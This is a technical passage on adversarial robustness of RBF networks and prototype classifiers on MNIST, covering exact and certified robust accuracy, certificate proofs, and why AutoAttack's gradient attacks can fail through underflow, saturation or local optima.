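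RSLVQ's sums of exponentials and cross-entropy loss make it more like the RBF network than GLVQ is. Its failure is therefore a reason not to assume that GLVQ's exact results hold for the RBF network, although an L∞ budget of 0.3 is far harsher than the L2 budgets in the AAAI study. The nearest-neighbour classifier's boundary doesn't depend on a loss. The decision rule alone places each piece of it halfway between two training images of different classes.

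### Distances between digits and the choice of budget

A classifier can have high exact robust accuracy only if the classes are far enough apart, as MNIST's evidently are at these budgets. For more than half of the test digits, no valid image within a distance of 1.5 has a nearest training image of a different digit. An ordinary network's low robustness at the same budget must therefore come from where it puts its boundaries, since a much simpler classifier does better on the same digits.

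This makes the attack scores of the RBF network less surprising. The network scores 61.9% at ε = 1.0, while GLVQ with 256 prototypes per class achieves 69.7% at the larger budget of 1.5. At ε = 1.58, the RBF network scores 29.9%, well below the nearest-neighbour classifier's exact 47.3%. Simple distance-based models actually achieve scores in this range on MNIST, so the RBF network's scores aren't evidence that the attack failed. But they are only upper limits, and the network's true robust accuracy could be below that range.

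Small differences in ε also matter at the budgets in common use. The nearest-neighbour classifier loses 4.8 percentage points of robust accuracy between ε = 1.5 and ε = 1.58. By ε = 2 it has lost more than half of the robust accuracy it had at 1.5, whereas GLVQ has lost less than a quarter. Testing only at ε = 0.3 would show hardly any difference between the two, with exact robust accuracies of 93.6% for nearest neighbour and 93.2% for GLVQ.

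For L∞ budgets, only the denominator changes. It becomes twice the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the two prototypes, because the attacker can change every pixel by the full budget. At an L∞ budget of 0.1, GLVQ with 256 prototypes per class has an exact robust accuracy of 80.9%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier has a certified robust accuracy of 78.3%. Earlier GLVQ models scored very low at a budget of 0.3, which suggests that many images can be attacked successfully at 0.3 but not at 0.1.

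An appendix by Voráček and Hein shows that MNIST is an unusually favourable case. They repeated the calculations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a clean accuracy of 35.7% and an exact robust accuracy of 25.7% at an L2 budget of 0.25, while GLVQ had 48.6% and 37.9%. About three quarters of the photographs that these models classify correctly are still classified correctly under any perturbation within that budget, but the models misclassify more than half of the photographs without any attack. At a budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, GLVQ's exact robust accuracy is 41.5%, far below the certified 58.4% of a network trained for provable robustness. L2 distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same kind of object, but it works well on centred handwritten digits, where a classifier can use it to get both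 high clean accuracy and robustness without special training.

### The accuracy of AutoAttack on prototype classifiers

In the AAAI study, Saralajew and colleagues cite Voráček and Hein for the assumption that AutoAttack is nearly exact on shallow prototype models. Voráček and Hein used AutoAttack on classifiers that compare images by L∞ distance, where they could calculate only lower bounds on robust accuracy. They had no reason to attack the L2 classifiers, because they could calculate those models' robust accuracy exactly. Comparing AutoAttack's results with those exact values would test the assumption best.

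The following table shows the certified robust accuracy and the AutoAttack score on MNIST, both in per cent, for different L∞ budgets. The exact robust accuracy lies between the two.

| Classifier with L∞ distance | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 93.52 / 93.52 | 80.76 / 81.04 | 61.29 / 62.94 |
| PNPC | 91.19 / 91.19 | 78.68 / 78.86 | 65.58 / 65.96 |

At ε = 0.1 the two figures are equal, so AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every image that has one. At ε = 0.3 it missed adversarial examples for at most 28 of the 10,000 test images with GLVQ and at most 18 with PNPC. At ε = 0.4 the maximum for GLVQ rises to 165. The actual numbers may be smaller, because some of these images may be robust even though the bound is too loose to prove it.

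The measured score also depends on the choice of attack. Saralajew and colleagues attacked the same GLVQ model with PGD in 2020 and obtained a score of 83.61% at ε = 0.3. Since the exact value is at most 81.04%, PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 257 images, at least nine times as many as AutoAttack missed. Still, PGD's error was below 3 percentage points, which is small compared with the possible error of 62 points for the RBF network at an L2 budget of 1.0.

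The L∞ results are good evidence about the models Voráček and Hein tested, but those models are rather easy to attack in one respect. AutoAttack needs a logit for each class, and Voráček and Hein used the negative distance to the nearest prototype of that class. The L∞ distance between two valid images is at most 1, so if the prototypes are valid images, every logit lies between −1 and 0. Even with a logit of 0 for the right digit and −1 for each of the other nine, the probability of the right digit is only about 0.23, which is too low for the cross-entropy gradient to round to zero. An RBF network's logits have no such limit, because its weights have no fixed bound.

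The L∞ models are hard to attack with gradients, because the gradient of an L∞ distance usually involves only the pixel with the largest difference. The good result may be largely due to the gradient-free Square Attack, which was strong under L∞ but weak under L2 in Croce and Hein's tests. Success under L∞ therefore may not carry over to the L2 tests in the AAAI study. It also does not extend to every classifier with prototypes. When Voráček and Hein placed prototypes in the feature space of a deep network, the classifier scored 70.3% under a different attack but had a certified score of only 40.5%, and either figure could be far from the true robust accuracy.

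The nearest-neighbour classifier allows an indirect check for L2. Schott and colleagues attacked what was presumably the same classifier, since its clean accuracy was also 96.9%, and reported a score of 53% at ε = 1.5. The exact value is 52.1%. Their median for the smallest perturbation found was 1.5, and the exact median must lie between 1.5 and 1.58. So older attacks, without direct gradients, came within about a percentage point of the exact score, provided that the attacked images were representative of the test set. Prototype models therefore seem fairly easy to attack well under this norm too, which is encouraging, but those attacks did not include AutoAttack.

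A direct test would take little computation, because the GLVQ model in the AAAI study has only 20 prototypes. Each correctly classified image requires at most 18 quadratic programs, each involving the two prototypes of the correct class. At ε = 1.58, Saralajew and colleagues reported a certified robust accuracy of 14.0% for this model, using the hypothesis margin, and 44.6% under AutoAttack. The exact calculation would replace that 30-point range with a single number and measure AutoAttack's error on a shallow model with the same images, norm and budget as the RBF network. It would not give the RBF network's robust accuracy, because the hyperplane formula does not apply to that network's curved boundaries.

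## What can be proved about RBF networks

An RBF network has curved decision boundaries, but each unit's response falls smoothly with distance from its center, so a small perturbation can change the response only by a limited amount. If the correct class leads by more than the perturbation can take away, the perturbation can't change the decision. Such arguments give valid proofs for some RBF networks, though the number of images they cover depends heavily on how crudely they bound the change.

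### The steepest slope of a Gaussian unit

A unit with squared distance responds with exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance from the image to the centre. As d grows, the response falls at the rate

(2d/σ)·exp(−d²/σ).

This rate is zero at the centre and almost zero far away. Setting its derivative to zero gives d = √(σ/2), where the rate reaches its maximum of

L = √(2/σ)·e^(−1/2).

With σ = 58, the unit's response is steepest at a distance of about 5.4, and L is 0.113. Moving the image by ε changes d by at most ε, so the response changes by at most 0.113ε.

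Suppose the weights of each class are non-negative and add up to 1, as in the RBF-norm variant. A class score is then a weighted average of responses, so it can't change faster than the steepest unit. In the worst case, the right class's score falls by 0.113ε while a wrong class's score rises by as much, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 0.225ε. A gap of 0.3 is safe up to ε = 0.3 / 0.225 = 1.33. With σ = 5, L rises to 0.384 and the same gap is safe only up to 0.39. These figures are illustrative, not results from the AAAI study. They also hold for the new CBC, because the differences between its presence and absence weights add up to at most 1 in absolute value.

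CBC is trained toward the same lead of 0.3. If every temperature stayed at 58, this training would reward a provable radius of up to 1.33. But the temperatures are trainable, and a network can reach the same lead by lowering σ, which weakens the proof.

Saralajew and colleagues don't state which kernel their starting value of 58 belongs to. They took it from the formula

σ = −(mean distance + standard deviation) / ln p₀,

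where p₀ is a small response, for example 0.01, that a unit should give at a fairly large distance. With p₀ = 0.01, a σ of 58 requires the mean and standard deviation to add up to 267. No two valid images are more than 28 apart, so plain distances can't produce that number, while squared distances, which go up to 784, can. A plain-distance unit with σ = 58 would also respond with more than 0.6 to every valid image. So 58 probably belongs to the squared kernel. The researchers don't report the temperatures after training, but they mention that some became so small that the units concerned learned nothing. The radius of 1.33 therefore can't be carried over to their trained networks.

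### Free weights and temperatures

The plain RBF network has no limit on its weights. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (2017) notes that an RBF network with fixed, finite parameters still has a maximum slope if its units do. So every correctly classified image has some radius within which its classification provably cannot change, but that radius may be tiny.

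Let hₖ be the output of unit k, Lₖ its steepest slope, and βₖ its weight for the right class minus its weight for a wrong class. The gap between the two classes is Σβₖhₖ, and a perturbation of length ε changes it by at most ε·Σ|βₖ|Lₖ. The provable radius against that wrong class is therefore the gap divided by Σ|βₖ|Lₖ. Multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies both quantities by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged, so a radius can't be proved from the gap without knowing the weights. Training with cross-entropy can enlarge the gap just by enlarging the weights, without moving any boundary.

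The provable radius is small when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Take two units with σ = 58, responses of 0.52 and 0.50, and βₖ of 1 and −1. The gap is 0.02, which gives a provable radius of 0.089. The boundary of this network lies halfway between the two centres, so the true radius r can be calculated exactly. If the centres lie on opposite sides of the image, 12.5 apart, r is 0.091, very close to the bound. If they are only 1 apart, r is 1.14. The bound is much too low in this case because the two responses rise and fall nearly together, but the calculation adds their changes as if they were independent.

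Kernel theory offers a better bound for such cases when all units share one temperature. A kernel is a similarity function, here the unit response itself, that one can write as the inner product of two vectors in a larger space. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (2026) works out the smallest possible limit on how fast the map into that space can change, with an explicit result for the Gaussian kernel. In the notation used here the limit is √(2/σ), or 0.186 at σ = 58. Multiplying it by

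N = √( Σⱼ Σₖ βⱼβₖ·exp(−‖wⱼ − wₖ‖²/σ) )

gives a limit on the slope of the gap. N is small when units with opposite weights have centres close together. For the centres that are 1 apart, the provable radius rises from 0.089 to 0.58. For those 12.5 apart it drops slightly, to 0.079. Both bounds are valid, so one may use whichever is larger.

Small temperatures cause another problem. A unit with σ = 5 has its steepest slope, 0.384, about 1.6 from its centre. At a distance of 6 the slope is only 0.002, and a perturbation of length 1 can't raise it above 0.014. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore used the slope near the image. They proved that, for any radius R,

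r ≥ min( R, gap / steepest slope of the gap within R ),

where one takes the smallest result over the wrong classes and is free to choose the best R.

Hein and Andriushchenko applied this to Gaussian kernel classifiers with unrestricted weights, which have the same form as an RBF network with one shared temperature. The squared slope of the gap is a sum over all pairs of centres. They bounded each pair separately, although different pairs can take their worst values at different points near the image, and called the result "not very tight". Their classifiers used all 60,000 training images as centres, which makes 3.6 billion pairs, and this required so much computation that they calculated guarantees only for the best parameter settings. An RBF network with 20 centres has only 400 pairs, so computation would not be an obstacle.

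For neural networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST without regularization, the guarantee from a global slope averaged 0.69 times the guarantee from a local one. With other training methods and on colour photographs, the ratio was as low as 0.13.

### Theorems 1 and 2

Saralajew and colleagues instead worked with ratios of responses. Moving the image a distance s away from a centre multiplies a plain-distance unit's response by exp(−s/σ), where σ is the unit's temperature, and moving it s towards the centre multiplies the response by exp(s/σ). By the triangle inequality, no perturbation of length s can change the response by a larger factor. These factors are most extreme for the smallest temperature in the network, σ_min, so the proof uses σ_min for every unit.

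Let aₖ and bₖ be the right class's weights for the presence and absence of pattern k, and a′ₖ and b′ₖ those of a wrong class. The attacker wants to shrink the responses that help the right class and enlarge those that hurt it. Grouping the terms accordingly gives

P = Σ(aₖ + b′ₖ)hₖ,  Q = Σ(a′ₖ + bₖ)hₖ,  B = Σ(bₖ − b′ₖ).

The gap for the unaltered image is P − Q + B. After a perturbation of length s it is still at least

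P·exp(−s/σ_min) − Q·exp(s/σ_min) + B.

This expression falls steadily as s grows, and solving a quadratic equation gives the point where it reaches zero:

T = σ_min · ln[ (B + √(B² + 4PQ)) / (2Q) ].

By Theorem 1, r is at least the smallest T over all wrong classes. If absent patterns don't count as evidence, B is 0, P and Q are the scores of the two classes, and T simplifies to (σ_min/2)·ln(P/Q).

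Theorem 2 covers squared distances. Here the effect of a perturbation also depends on how far away the centre is. Going from 2 to 3 adds 5 to a squared distance, while going from 12 to 13 adds 25. Let D be the distance from the image to the farthest centre. Saralajew and colleagues show that a perturbation of length s changes every squared distance by at most 3s² + 2Ds. Setting this equal to T and solving for s gives

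r ≥ −D/3 + √(D²/9 + T/3).

### Sources of looseness

Like the hypothesis margin, both proofs allow for a perturbation that moves the image straight away from every centre that helps the right class and towards every centre that helps the wrong one. A single perturbation can rarely do this. If both classes count the presence of the same pattern as evidence, the proofs even allow that pattern's response to shrink for one class while it grows for the other.

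The earlier GLVQ example, with distances of 5 and 8 and centres 6 apart, shows the effect. An RBF network with one unit per class, equal weights and equal temperatures has the same hyperplane as its boundary, so r is again 3.25. The table gives the radius that each calculation can prove.

| Calculation | σ = 58 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope of each unit anywhere | 1.41 | 0.01 |
| Steepest slope of each unit near the image | 1.44 | 0.30 |
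| Kernel bound with N | 1.78 | 0.01 |
| Theorem 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Exact value | 3.25 | 3.25 |

Theorem 2 guarantees a radius less than a third of the true one. It still does much better than the slope bounds at σ = 5, because both responses, and therefore their difference, are tiny there, but their ratio is still large.

Adding a unit whose centre is 12 away and whose weight is close to zero hardly changes the decision or the exact value, but it raises D from 8 to 12 and lowers the radius from Theorem 2 to 0.74. If the new unit's temperature is also a quarter of the others', the radius drops to 0.20. One unimportant unit can therefore weaken the certificate of the whole network. The slope calculation avoids this because it multiplies each unit's slope by that unit's weight.

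Replacing 3s² with s² avoids some of the loss. This is valid because a perturbation of length s can raise a squared distance by at most s² + 2Ds and lower it by at most 2Ds. In the example without the extra unit, the replacement raises the radius from 1.02 to 1.14.

### Certificates and attack scores

The next table gives the certified robust accuracy, then the AutoAttack score, from the AAAI study. Both are percentages at an L2 budget of 1.0. Only Robust CBC was trained for robustness.

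| Distance and temperature | New CBC | RBF-norm | Robust CBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, one per unit | 0.2 / 68.1 | 0.7 / 57.7 | 15.2 / 62.8 |
| Squared, shared | 5.5 / 66.6 | 8.7 / 53.9 | 16.3 / 60.6 |
| Plain, one per unit | 23.8 / 54.6 | 25.5 / 54.3 | 35.0 / 61.3 |
| Plain, shared | 36.0 / 61.5 | 27.1 / 52.1 | 35.1 / 61.0 |

In the top row, the two measures rank the new CBC and Robust CBC in opposite order. The ranges for their exact robust accuracy overlap, so either model could be more robust.

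The certified figures also rise as weaknesses in the proof are removed. Sharing one temperature removes the problem with σ_min, and CBC's certified figure rises from 0.2% to 5.5% while its attack score falls slightly. Using plain distances removes D from the formula, and the certified figure rises to 23.8% and then 36.0%, although both attack scores are lower than those for squared distances. These models were trained separately, so part of the rise could be real. But a real improvement from almost nothing to over a third would be surprising when the attack scores fell, so CBC's 0.2% is most likely a failure of the proof.

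Robust CBC's accuracy depends on how much weight its loss gives to misclassified images. With a weight of 0.09, the model had a clean accuracy of 87.2% and the certified robust accuracy of 16.3% shown in the table. With a weight of 1, clean accuracy rose to 92.5%, but certified robust accuracy fell to 0.5%, below the ordinary CBC's 5.5%.

The bottom row is the most relevant to why models not trained for robustness score well. RBF-norm, which trains with ordinary cross-entropy, is provably robust on at least 27.1% of the test images at ε = 1.0. At ε = 1.58, the figure is at least 12.9% for RBF-norm and 17.4% for the new CBC, while Schott and colleagues' ordinary network is robust on at most 8% at the smaller budget of 1.5. So exponential units without robustness training can resist small perturbations better than an ordinary network, and for these two models that conclusion doesn't rely on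 a failed attack. The true figures may be well above the certified ones, since for GLVQ an exact calculation nearly doubled the figure certified by a triangle-inequality bound.

A third theorem covers the variants that use flat surfaces in place of reference points, but its radius is half that of Theorem 1. This halving is unnecessary. It comes from an extra use of the triangle inequality, which led the researchers to conclude that a perturbation of length s can change the distance to a surface by 2s, when it can change it by at most s. The point on the surface nearest to the original image is at most s farther from the perturbed one, and the new nearest point can't be farther away than that. Swapping the two images gives the same limit in the other direction. With plain distances, removing the halving doubles every certified radius.

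The new CBC with flat surfaces, plain distances and one shared temperature has a published certified accuracy of 63.7% at ε = 0.5 and 16.0% at ε = 1.0. The discussion by Saralajew and colleagues implies that they computed these figures with the halved bound. If so, the 63.7% also holds at ε = 1.0, where the model's accuracy under attack is 80.6%. Its exact robust accuracy at ε = 1.0 would then be between 63.7% and 80.6%, with no robustness training.

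### The missing certificate of the plain RBF network

Saralajew and colleagues gave no certificate for the plain RBF network, and their theorems assume weights that behave like probabilities, but the argument works without that assumption. Let P be the sum of βₖhₖ over the units with positive βₖ, and Q the sum of |βₖ|hₖ over those with negative βₖ. The gap is P − Q, and after a perturbation of length s it is at least P·exp(−s/σ_min) − Q·exp(s/σ_min), as before. Hence T = (σ_min/2)·ln(P/Q). The step from plain to squared distances in Theorem 2 also works here.

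The certificate may not be useful in practice. With σ_min = 58 and D = 12, scores of P = 0.5 and Q = 0.2 give a provable radius of 0.99. With P = 10 and Q = 9.7, the gap is still 0.3, but the radius is only 0.04. Unrestricted weights allow this kind of cancellation, so the network's certified accuracy at ε = 1.0 could easily be as low as CBC's 0.2%. Its robust accuracy would then be known only to lie between 0.2% and its attack score of 61.9%, a range almost as wide as without a certificate.

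### An exact test in 21 dimensions

An exact calculation would settle the question for each image, and the small number of centres makes one less hopeless than it looks. For a perturbation η, the squared distance to centre k is

‖x + η − wₖ‖² = ‖x − wₖ‖² + 2⟨η, x − wₖ⟩ + ‖η‖².

The first term is fixed. The second depends only on how far η goes in the direction x − wₖ, and the third only on the length of η. With 20 centres, the outputs therefore depend on η through at most 21 numbers, namely how far it goes in each of 20 directions and its length, whatever the weights and temperatures. Two perturbations that agree on these numbers produce identical outputs, even if they change different pixels.

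If all units share one temperature, the number drops to 19. Any part of η at right angles to all 20 directions multiplies every response by the same factor, so it can't change which class wins. With separate temperatures, it can change the winning class because it weakens the units with small σ more than the others.

This reduction ignores the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1, which gives the attacker more freedom. A radius proven this way therefore also holds for valid images, but a misclassified point found this way may not be a valid image and has to be checked.

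Even in 21 dimensions, the problem is harder than for GLVQ. The boundary is curved, so the search can end in a local minimum, and trying ten values in each dimension would take 10²¹ evaluations. The usual method is branch and bound, which divides the region into pieces, computes limits on the outputs in each, discards those that are provably safe and subdivides the rest. It works only if the limits become tight as the pieces shrink. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) proves that its limits on kernel values have this property. Gaussian processes are statistical models that, like RBF networks, predict with weighted sums of kernels. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is unclear whether 21 is few enough.

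*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) presents SAVer, a verifier that can handle Gaussian units. It works on support vector machines, which add up weighted kernel responses centred on selected training images. SAVer replaces each pixel with a range of values and computes the range of the output. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) mentions SAVer as the only known verification method for support vector machines.

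Simple interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. If x lies between −c and c, it puts x − x between −2c and 2c, although the answer is always 0. Theorem 1 has the same weakness, since it allows one pattern's response to shrink and grow at once. Ranzato and Zanella reduce this weakness by writing every quantity as a linear function of the pixel changes plus a single error term, so that the linear parts cancel. They approximate the exponential by a straight line with a known error. In a small example with a polynomial kernel, interval arithmetic put the output between −9.2 and 12.7, which leaves the class undecided. The linear version put it between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the class can't change.

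We can't yet use SAVer to answer the question about the RBF network, because Ranzato and Zanella designed and tested it for L∞ budgets. A box of pixel ranges that contains every perturbation with an L2 length of up to 1 must let each pixel change by up to 1, so it covers every valid image. A version for the RBF network would have to work with L2 lengths directly, perhaps in the 21 reduced coordinates. Attackers could also search those coordinates without gradients, and the search takes little enough computation to repeat from many starting points.

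## How an attack can fail on an RBF network

Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack depend on gradients, and they can fail to get a useful gradient from an RBF network even though its formula is smooth everywhere. The network is nearly flat far from its centres, so its gradients there are very small, and computers round very small numbers to zero. The network can then score better against these attacks even though no image needs a larger perturbation to be misclassified.

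### Gradient masking and its forms

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients don't help an attack to find adversarial examples that exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish models that learn to mask their gradients from defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They call the latter effect "obfuscated gradients" and describe three forms of it:

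- *Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect. The usual causes are steps without a derivative, such as JPEG compression of the input, and numerical instability.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from models that make random choices at test time, so that a gradient computed from one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long chains of computation, for example when a defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output.

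An RBF network makes no random choices and has only one layer of units, but its gradients can still vanish because an exponential flattens out with distance. Under the scheme of Athalye et al., rounding such a gradient to zero counts as numerical instability, and so as shattering. They also count a differentiable model's gradients as shattered if following them doesn't lead to the highest loss overall. Both problems can arise unintentionally in an RBF network.

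### Distant units

The slope formula from the proofs, (2d/σ)·exp(−d²/σ), also gives the length of a unit's gradient at a distance d from its centre. At a squared distance of 50, a unit with σ = 58 responds with 0.42 and has a gradient of length 0.10, which is large enough for an attack to use. With σ = 0.4, the response is e⁻¹²⁵, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Most machine-learning code uses 32-bit numbers, the smallest positive one being about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this response as zero, which is called underflow. The gradient contains the response as a factor, so it becomes zero too. Any unit's response underflows once d²/σ exceeds about 104.

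Underflow may also explain why some of the units that Saralajew and colleagues trained learned nothing once their temperatures had shrunk. The derivatives that training uses to move a centre or widen a unit also contain the unit's response as a factor, so a unit that underflows on every training image can't recover.

A small gradient does not by itself weaken an attack. For L∞ budgets, Croce and Hein's version of PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and for L2 budgets it divides the gradient by its length. Gradients of length 0.10 and 0.0001 therefore produce steps of the same size. But a zero gradient has no direction, so the attack stays at its current point.

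Under an L2 budget, the attack stalls well before the gradient reaches zero. AutoAttack's code divides the gradient by its length plus 10⁻¹², which avoids dividing by zero, so a gradient of length 10⁻¹⁵ produces only a thousandth of the intended step. At a squared distance of 50, a unit's gradient is shorter than 10⁻¹² once σ is below about 1.7, but its response doesn't underflow until σ is below 0.48.

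AutoAttack's scale-free loss can help if all the scores are tiny but several units still respond. Croce and Hein call it the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the score of the right class, z_w is the highest wrong score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third largest scores overall. The value lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive only when the class changes. AutoAttack's targeted version needs a different denominator because this one would keep the loss at −1 whenever the chosen wrong class had the third largest score.

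The DLR loss fails when only one unit responds. Every class score is then a weight times the same response. The loss is a ratio of score differences, so the response cancels, leaving the loss constant and its gradient zero.

Suppose an image is 5 away from a right centre and √50, or about 7.07, away from a wrong one, and the centres are 10 apart. If the two units have equal weights and the same temperature, the boundary lies halfway between the centres, and the image's distance from it, r, is (50 − 25) / 20 = 1.25 for every σ. With σ = 58, the responses are 0.65 and 0.42. FAB, the attack that treats the boundary as flat, would start with an estimate of 1.29, close to the true distance.

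With σ = 0.4, the right unit responds with 7 × 10⁻²⁸ and the wrong one underflows. The network still classifies the image correctly, but all of the gradient comes from the right unit and points directly away from its centre. The flat approximation puts the boundary only 0.04 away in that direction, but even a perturbation of 1.3 that way would leave the image nearer to the right centre, 6.3 from it and 6.7 from the wrong one. The cross-entropy gradient is far shorter than 10⁻¹², so an attack that follows it under an L2 budget doesn't move the image at all.

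Square Attack uses only the scores, which also provide little useful information. The wrong unit's response stays at zero until the image has moved about 0.62 towards that unit's centre. A random perturbation of length 1.3 in 784 dimensions typically moves the image only about 1.3 / 28 = 0.05 towards any given point. Until the wrong unit responds, the scores depend only on the image's distance from the right centre.

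Switching to 64-bit numbers would not solve this. They can represent e⁻¹²⁵, but the wrong unit's gradient would still be about 10²⁷ times shorter than the right unit's, so the direction would hardly change. An attack on the logarithms of the two responses would work. The logarithms differ by (50 − 25) / 0.4 = 62.5, and the gradient of this difference has length 50 and is parallel to the line through the centres. Dividing 62.5 by 50 gives 1.25, the exact value of r.

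Underflow is unlikely to explain much of the plain RBF network's score of 61.9%. If every unit underflows on some images, the network gives all those images the same answer, which can be right for only one digit, or about a tenth of the test set. In the two-unit example, the attack fails because all the units are narrow. One wide unit with a response of 0.4 would normally outweigh responses near 10⁻²⁸. If all the units were as narrow as σ = 0.4, the nearest centre would usually determine the class, as in GLVQ, which reached a clean accuracy of only 80.5% with 20 prototypes. The RBF network's clean accuracy of 92.2% suggests that it combines several responses.

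### Saturated cross-entropy

Scores can also be too large for an attack on cross-entropy. The gradient of this loss is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the image, p_y is the probability of the right class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is close to 1, every term has a factor close to 0.

If a network's three highest scores are 15 (for the right class), 3 and −1, the second-place class has a probability of about e⁻¹², or 6 × 10⁻⁶, which gives a small but usable gradient. Multiplying all the weights by 10 changes no decision, but it increases the right class's lead from 12 to 120. The second-place probability falls to about e⁻¹²⁰, which underflows, so the gradient is exactly zero. The DLR loss is −12/16 = −0.75 in both cases.

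The gradient disappears in stages as the right class's lead in score grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to 1 at a lead of about 17, so the term that would lower the right score becomes zero, while the terms that raise wrong scores remain. At a lead of about 28, the probability of the second class is around 10⁻¹², and L2 steps start to shrink unless the scores have steep slopes. At about 104, the remaining terms also round to zero.

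Croce and Hein tried dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 for the photograph classifier whose cross-entropy gradient had vanished. This alone made the same 100-step PGD attack much more effective.

Better step sizes didn't help the attacks that used cross-entropy. On the full test set, Croce and Hein attacked the same classifier with six versions of PGD and their own version, which sets the step size automatically. With cross-entropy, all seven left the accuracy at 78.94%. When the six PGD versions instead maximized the highest wrong logit minus the right one, accuracy fell to between 40% and 43%. This simpler loss still depends on the scale of the logits, but its gradient doesn't contain the probabilities that vanish in the cross-entropy gradient.

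In AutoAttack, saturation should therefore disable only the cross-entropy attack. FAB uses the gradients of the raw scores, and Square Attack compares the scores themselves. Across the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, the DLR attack was always within 12 points of the best single attack on each model, whereas the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

An RBF network trained with cross-entropy can reach large scores, because nothing limits its weights. But confident errors greatly increase that loss. The plain RBF network misclassifies about 8% of the test images. If it has a similar error rate on the training images, and the wrong class typically outscores the correct one by 28, these errors alone would add 0.08 × 28 = 2.2 to the average loss. A network that gave all ten digits equal probability would have an average loss of only 2.3. Widespread saturation is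 therefore unlikely unless the network is much less confident in its errors than in its correct answers.

Large scores can also reduce precision near the boundary. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) shows that rounding can make an attack fail because relative errors grow as an image approaches the boundary. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding can make two different class scores of that size equal. According to the same paper, losses that discard some of the logits do worse when rounding is the main reason a model looks too robust. The DLR loss uses at most five of the ten logits, so it may not help against this kind of error.

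### Probabilities in place of logits

An evaluator can cause saturation by accident. Many programs end a classifier with softmax, the function that converts logits to probabilities, while AutoAttack expects the logits. If the right class's logit leads by 40, its probability rounds to 1, and the probability of the class in second place is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The DLR loss can't correct for this. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, but softmax compresses large differences much more than small ones. The ratio of differences in the loss becomes almost exactly 1 and stays there when the image changes a little.

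This mistake can disable all four attacks. The gradients of both losses, and those that FAB needs, are too small for an L2 step. The stored difference stays at 1 after a small change, so Square Attack can't detect progress until the lead has fallen to about 17. Removing the softmax restores the information without changing the model's decisions.

CBC's scores are also probabilities, but CBC computes them without a softmax, and they change as gradually as the units' responses do. No class can lead by more than 1, which is too small a lead to saturate cross-entropy. The same is true of the L∞ prototype classifiers. Saralajew and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can check which outputs AutoAttack received from the plain RBF network.

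### Local optima between centres

An attack can follow a strong, accurate gradient and still climb to a peak that is too low to change the classification. Suppose a wide unit gives the right class a nearly constant score of 0.5 around an image, and two narrow units with σ = 0.1 add to the score of a wrong class. Unit A has a weight of 0.4 and is centred 0.5 to the left of the image. Unit B has a weight of 1 and is centred 1 above the image.

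At the image, A contributes a slope of about 0.33 and B about 0.0009, so the gradient points towards A. An attack that follows the gradient in short steps reaches A's centre and stays there, because every small step away lowers the loss. The wrong class scores only 0.4 at that point, which is not enough to change the decision. But moving the image about 0.74 towards B would cause an error.

If A and B supported different digits, AutoAttack's targeted runs would help, because A has little effect on a run aimed at B's digit. B's slope would still have to stand out from those of the wide units. If A and B support the same digit, the attack needs a better starting point or longer steps. Square Attack may jump from one peak to another, but it has only 5,000 queries and still has to find a good direction in 784 dimensions. FAB follows local slopes, so it can fail in the same way as PGD.

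Step length can greatly affect an attack's success, as Croce and Hein found on another photograph classifier. PGD on the untargeted DLR loss reduced accuracy to 54.84% with steps of a tenth of the budget and to 35.15% with steps of twice the budget. They describe PGD with such long steps as an informed random search. Nine targeted runs of their automatic version of PGD reduced accuracy to 29.73%. AutoAttack's first PGD steps are also twice the budget, which makes it somewhat less likely to get stuck at nearby peaks in the loss.

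At the AAAI study's budgets, wide units probably cause few such problems. A unit with σ = 58 is steepest at a distance of 5.4 from its centre, and its slope changes little within a distance of 1, so its output is almost linear across the region the attacker may search. Only narrow units with centres close to the image can create separate peaks there, and that should be rare with 20 centres for all 10,000 test images.

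A smooth formula doesn't guarantee gradients that an attack can use. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks that contained no component known to shatter gradients. The researchers also checked for numerical anomalies and found none. Their networks had a convolutional front end, so the result doesn't show that RBF networks behave the same way.

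### AutoAttack's warnings

*AutoAttack* has included automatic checks since September 2021, according to the software's description on Ecosyste.ms. One check warns when a model's outputs look like probabilities. Another checks for zero gradients, but only for the DLR loss and only at the start of each run, so it gives no warning about a saturated cross-entropy gradient or a gradient that becomes zero later. A tiny nonzero gradient, such as 10⁻²⁷, can also pass the check and still produce no L2 step.

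These warnings don't change the score, and an evaluator can overlook them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* calls AutoAttack's warning about randomized models "easy-to-miss". That warning recommends a version of the suite with only gradient attacks, but the paper also reports that this version can be ineffective against masked gradients. RBF networks aren't random, so evaluators should test them with the standard suite, which includes Square Attack.

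### Two effects of a smaller temperature

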